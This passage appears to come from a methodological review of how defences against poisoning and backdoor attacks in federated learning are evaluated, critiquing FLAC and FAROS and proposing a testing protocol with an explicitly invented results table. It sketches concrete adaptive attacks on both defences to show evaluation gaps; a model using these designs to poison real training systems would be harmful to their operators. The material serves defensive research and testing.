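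Dao and colleagues also found that researchers time their attacks differently. Some attackers act in a single round, some every few rounds and some in every round of a long period. Some researchers give all malicious clients the same poisoned data, which Dao and colleagues found to have a large effect on model poisoning. Two papers can therefore both report "10% malicious clients" but describe quite different attacks. Dao and colleagues' benchmark assumes an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule, so it is a good source of standard attacks for comparison but cannot replace an adaptive test.

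### Two recent multi-step defences

Two recent papers show how far current practice is from testing a whole defence's output. *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FLAC, which clusters the clients twice, clips the remaining models and averages them. Honest clients train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

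FLAC computes the distance between each pair of clients from their models and how those models changed over the last three rounds, then clusters the clients in two ways. The first clustering connects all clients by the shortest possible set of links, cuts the longest link and flags the tighter of the two resulting groups, on the assumption that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. The second finds dense groups and flags the most varied one. The server removes every client that either clustering flags.

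Yuan and colleagues tested FLAC on eight time-series datasets against the FLATS attack and three variants, and on three image datasets against label flipping, model replacement and 3DFed. FLAC had the highest accuracy of six defences in 15 of the 17 main comparisons. None of the attacks was built for FLAC, and none computed its objective on FLAC's final aggregate. 3DFed comes closest to an adaptive attack on FLAC, since it adjusts itself using feedback during training.

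A bigger problem is that FLAC is a defence against backdoors, but the paper reports only accuracy on ordinary test data, not the attack success rate. Without a defence, model replacement lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 45%, so these attacks caused damage that any operator would notice. The results support the claim that FLAC restores accuracy under these attacks, but they cannot show whether it removes a backdoor.

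Yuan and colleagues also removed one component at a time. On the time-series data, average accuracy was 63.2% with all of FLAC, 61.5% without clipping, 50.3% without the second clustering and 40.4% without the first. They used the same attack each time, so these results show only which steps stop that attack. Clipping looks nearly useless against it, and removing clipping raised accuracy on one dataset from 88.0% to 92.4%. But clipping might be the most important step against an attacker who could get past both clusterings.

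An evaluation of FLAC should directly attack the rule that the server ignores the clusterings if they flag more than half of the clients. Yuan and colleagues included this rule because they consider such a result unrealistic. Suppose six of 20 clients are malicious, and their updates are far from the honest ones and more spread out. The first clustering then separates the two groups and flags the tighter one, which contains the 14 honest clients. Because these are 70% of all clients, the server ignores the clusterings, and all six malicious models go on to the clipping step. A step-by-step attacker would never consider this attack, because it would be trying to look like an honest client. The attack is only a design so far, but testing it would take little time.

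Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, describe a defence that normalises the updates, rescales them, filters them and averages the originals of those that pass. The rescaling replaces each value $x$ with $|x|^{\varphi}$ and keeps its sign. With $\varphi = 3$, two values in the ratio 5 to 1 end up in the ratio 125 to 1, which is meant to expose a hidden backdoor. The server chooses the exponent anew in each round:

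$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\, e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their centre, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The filter then finds a core of clients most similar to all the others, averages their updates and keeps the clients closest to that average.

Hu and colleagues tested FAROS against model replacement, constrain-and-scale and a backdoor based on rare inputs. They took the attack settings from the paper on Scope, the earlier defence that FAROS improves on. The changing exponent is meant to counter an attacker who shifts between strong and stealthy updates, but no experiment includes an attacker who responds to the exponent, so again no attack targeted the output of the whole defence.

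Such an attacker can exploit $D_t$, because malicious updates affect it even if the filter later rejects them. Suppose 18 of 20 updates lie at a distance of 0.2 from the centre, and two malicious clients send nearly opposite updates at a distance of 1.8. The variance of the distances rises from 0 to 0.23. With $\varphi_{\max} = 3$ and $\kappa = 10$ (values chosen for illustration), the exponent drops from 3 to 1.2. The filter discards the two distant updates, but the defence now barely rescales any stealthy malicious update among the other 18.

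The reported gains are also hard to assess. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the rare-input backdoor against FAROS is 2.67% in the main table, 4.67% in the text and 4.42% in a later table that compares the components. For Scope, the two tables give 5.12% and 6.02%. If the tables describe the same experiment, repeated runs differ by one or two points, which is nearly as large as the improvement over Scope. Hu and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

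### A protocol

The following protocol is meant for a defence whose steps the evaluator has already described in full. The evaluator should:

- State what the attacker knows: the rule, its parameters, the honest updates, the server's clean data and its random draws. The main test assumes full information without the random draws, and further tests remove one item at a time.
- Run an end-to-end attack, with its objective on the final aggregate or the repaired model, and report which checks on its strength it passed.
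- Run a step-by-step attack and several standard attacks for comparison, including at least one very simple one.
- Test every subset of the defence's steps, from none to all, and optimise the attack again for each subset.
- Use several numbers of malicious clients, starting from one that is plausible for the intended deployment.
- Include non-IID data, with the method of division and its parameter, and at least one task harder than MNIST.
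- Repeat every run with different random seeds for the data, the training and the server's draws.
- Report accuracy without an attack for every subset, over all data and by class and client.
- Give the attack's computing budget, such as the number of candidates per round and the hours of processor time.
- Release the code for the defence and the attacks, along with the settings and the result of each run.

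Testing subsets of a defence's steps requires a rule for what happens when a step is missing. If a filter is missing, all clients pass. If the last step that combines updates is missing, the server takes a plain average. The remaining steps keep their original order. If a later step computes a threshold from the clients that pass a filter, removing that filter means the threshold is computed from all clients. The report has to state this because it can change how the later step behaves.

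The description should also state when the attack takes place. Dao and colleagues start from a model that has already converged, attack it for 300 rounds, then train for another 300 without the attack to see how long the backdoor lasts. Starting from a converged model saves time, but it tests only attacks that begin late in training.

An evaluation should also compare a resource-intensive defence with a simpler alternative given the same resources. Khan and colleagues did this for FedRecover, which estimates the updates honest clients would have sent and collects real ones only occasionally. In one setting, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

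### Counting the runs

A defence with three steps has $2^3 = 8$ subsets. With four numbers of malicious clients and three seeds, each attack takes

$$8 \times 4 \times 3 = 96 \text{ runs}$$

An end-to-end attack, a step-by-step attack and one standard attack together need 288 runs. Runs without an attack add 8 × 3 = 24, for a total of 312. Testing both IID and non-IID data doubles this to 624. At two hours each, the runs would take 52 days on one graphics processor or about a week on eight. A fourth step would double the number of subsets and therefore the total.

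Better software reduces simulation time. Dao and colleagues train the simulated clients in parallel, which made a round with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 more than seven times as fast as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

If resources are still short, the evaluator should first stop testing every subset with every number of malicious clients. The whole defence and the plain average still need testing with all four numbers, which takes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 runs. The other six subsets can be tested with just one, ideally close to where the whole defence begins to fail, which takes 6 × 3 = 18 runs. This reduces the runs per attack from 96 to 42, and the evaluator still learns what each step contributes.

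The next cut is to run the standard attacks only against the whole defence and the plain average. After that, the evaluator can drop the IID data, since defences usually do better there, and then any second dataset. The search for the end-to-end attack should keep its full budget, because a weak search makes all the other runs pointless. The runs without an attack should also stay, since there are few of them.

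Using fewer seeds is a poor way to save compute because a few runs can't rule out a high attack success rate. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a 63% success rate, since it would then fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same standard, an attack that fails in all ten runs could still have a 26% success rate. Three seeds are enough to compare subsets, but the main claim about the whole defence should be tested with ten. The evaluator should also choose the best attack using one set of seeds and report its results on new ones, so that lucky seeds don't inflate its reported success rate.

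### A model results table

The table uses invented numbers to show how the results for one backdoor might look. The example defence uses a filter, clipping and fine-tuning, and is tested on non-IID data with four malicious clients out of 20. Each success rate is the mean of its runs, and the last row also gives the range for the end-to-end attack.

| Steps in use | Accuracy, no attack | Success rate, best standard attack | Success rate, step-by-step | Success rate, end-to-end | Accuracy under end-to-end attack |
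|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 88% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Filter | 85% | 6% | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Clipping | 87% | 72% | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 35% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| Filter, clipping | 84% | 4% | 61% | 83% | 84% |
| Filter, fine-tuning | 82% | 3% | 22% | 58% | 81% |
| Clipping, fine-tuning | 83% | 21% | 54% | 70% | 82% |
| All three | 81% | 2% | 9% | 41% (28–55%) | 80% |

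The end-to-end attack has a success rate of 41% against the full defence, compared with 2% for the standard attacks. Removing fine-tuning raises the end-to-end attack's success rate to 83%, removing the filter raises it to 70% and removing clipping raises it to 58%, so all three steps contribute. An evaluator who ran only the standard attacks might conclude that clipping and fine-tuning add almost nothing to the filter. The defence lowers accuracy by seven points when nobody attacks. A second table should repeat the first and last rows for each number of malicious clients.

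The column for standard attacks gives the success rate of the best attack, not the average, because a real attacker would choose the one that works. Suppose one defence holds four attacks to 0% but lets a fifth succeed 95% of the time, while another holds all five to 20%. The first defence has a slightly better average, 19%, but an attacker using the best attack would succeed 95% of the time against it and only 20% of the time against the second.

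Accuracy and attack success rate also need separate columns. Zhang and colleagues combine them into one score by adding the share of the original accuracy that remains to one minus the attack success rate, so a perfect defence scores 2. A model that keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 25% of the time scores 1.75, as does a model that loses a quarter of its accuracy and has no backdoor, although an operator would treat the two very differently.

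Decentralised federated learning has no server, so clients aggregate the updates they receive from one another. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for backdoors in this setting, has each client run the defence locally and includes adaptive attacks. Each honest client has its own final aggregate, so the table should give the result for the worst-affected honest client as well as the mean across honest clients.

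The wording of the conclusion should claim no more than the experiment tested.

| Outcome | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The end-to-end attack succeeds and ordinary accuracy stays normal | "A full-information attacker with four of 20 clients defeats the defence on this task." |
| It succeeds only when the attacker sees the honest updates | "The defence fails under full information. We found no successful attack without access to the honest updates." |
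| It fails, and it passed the checks on its strength | "We found no successful attack with up to four of 20 clients within this computing budget." |
| It fails, and it also failed one of the checks | "The test is inconclusive." |
| Only standard or step-by-step attacks failed | "The defence stops these attacks. We did not test an attack on its final output." |
| The attack fails, but the model is no better than one trained on the server's own data | "The defence stops the attack but removes the benefit of federated learning." |

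None of these outcomes supports an unqualified claim that the defence is robust. A theorem can support a stronger claim, but only about the quantity it bounds and under its own assumptions. In the invented table, the runs against all three steps range from 28% to 55%, so any claim that the attack "succeeds" has to include the threshold and the number of runs that exceeded it.

### How many malicious clients are realistic

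Many evaluators assume that 20% of clients are malicious, and Khan and colleagues use this share in most of their experiments. One objection is that few deployed systems will ever face so many malicious clients. Khan and colleagues support this objection with a test on Stack Overflow text, where each of about 300,000 users is a client, so an attacker with 20% of them would control about 60,000 devices. At that share, Fang and colleagues' attack seriously damaged a plain average. Khan and colleagues describe the plain average as unaffected when less than 5% of clients are malicious, and they measured no effect below 2%.

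If this holds generally, a large phone network may not need an elaborate defence against untargeted attacks, and a defence that lowers accuracy by several points would do more harm than the attacker. This is a good reason to include the plain average and simple clipping in every evaluation, at a realistic share of compromised clients. But the threshold depends on the task, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found damage to a plain average at 0.01%. The Stack Overflow test also used only one untargeted attack, so its results don't apply to backdoors.

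The objection is much weaker for small groups of organisations, where one dishonest bank out of five is already 20% of the clients.

Even in a large network, the share of malicious clients in a single round can be far above their overall share. Suppose 5% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients per round, as in the Stack Overflow test. The chance that a given round includes at least ten malicious clients, or 20% of the sample, is about 0.016%. Over 1,500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 21%, and one such round can be enough for model replacement.

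High shares of malicious clients are also useful as a stress test. If a strong attack fails with 20% malicious clients, the defence will probably hold with 1%, because extra malicious clients never weaken the best possible attack. However, an attack's success at 20% is little evidence that it would succeed at 1%. The most informative figure is therefore the smallest number of malicious clients with which the attack succeeds. For 20 organisations, testing one, two, four and eight gives a good range. For a phone network, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% cover the plausible cases, and 10% can serve as the stress test. The main claim should rest on the share that the intended deployment could face, with the stress test reported separately.
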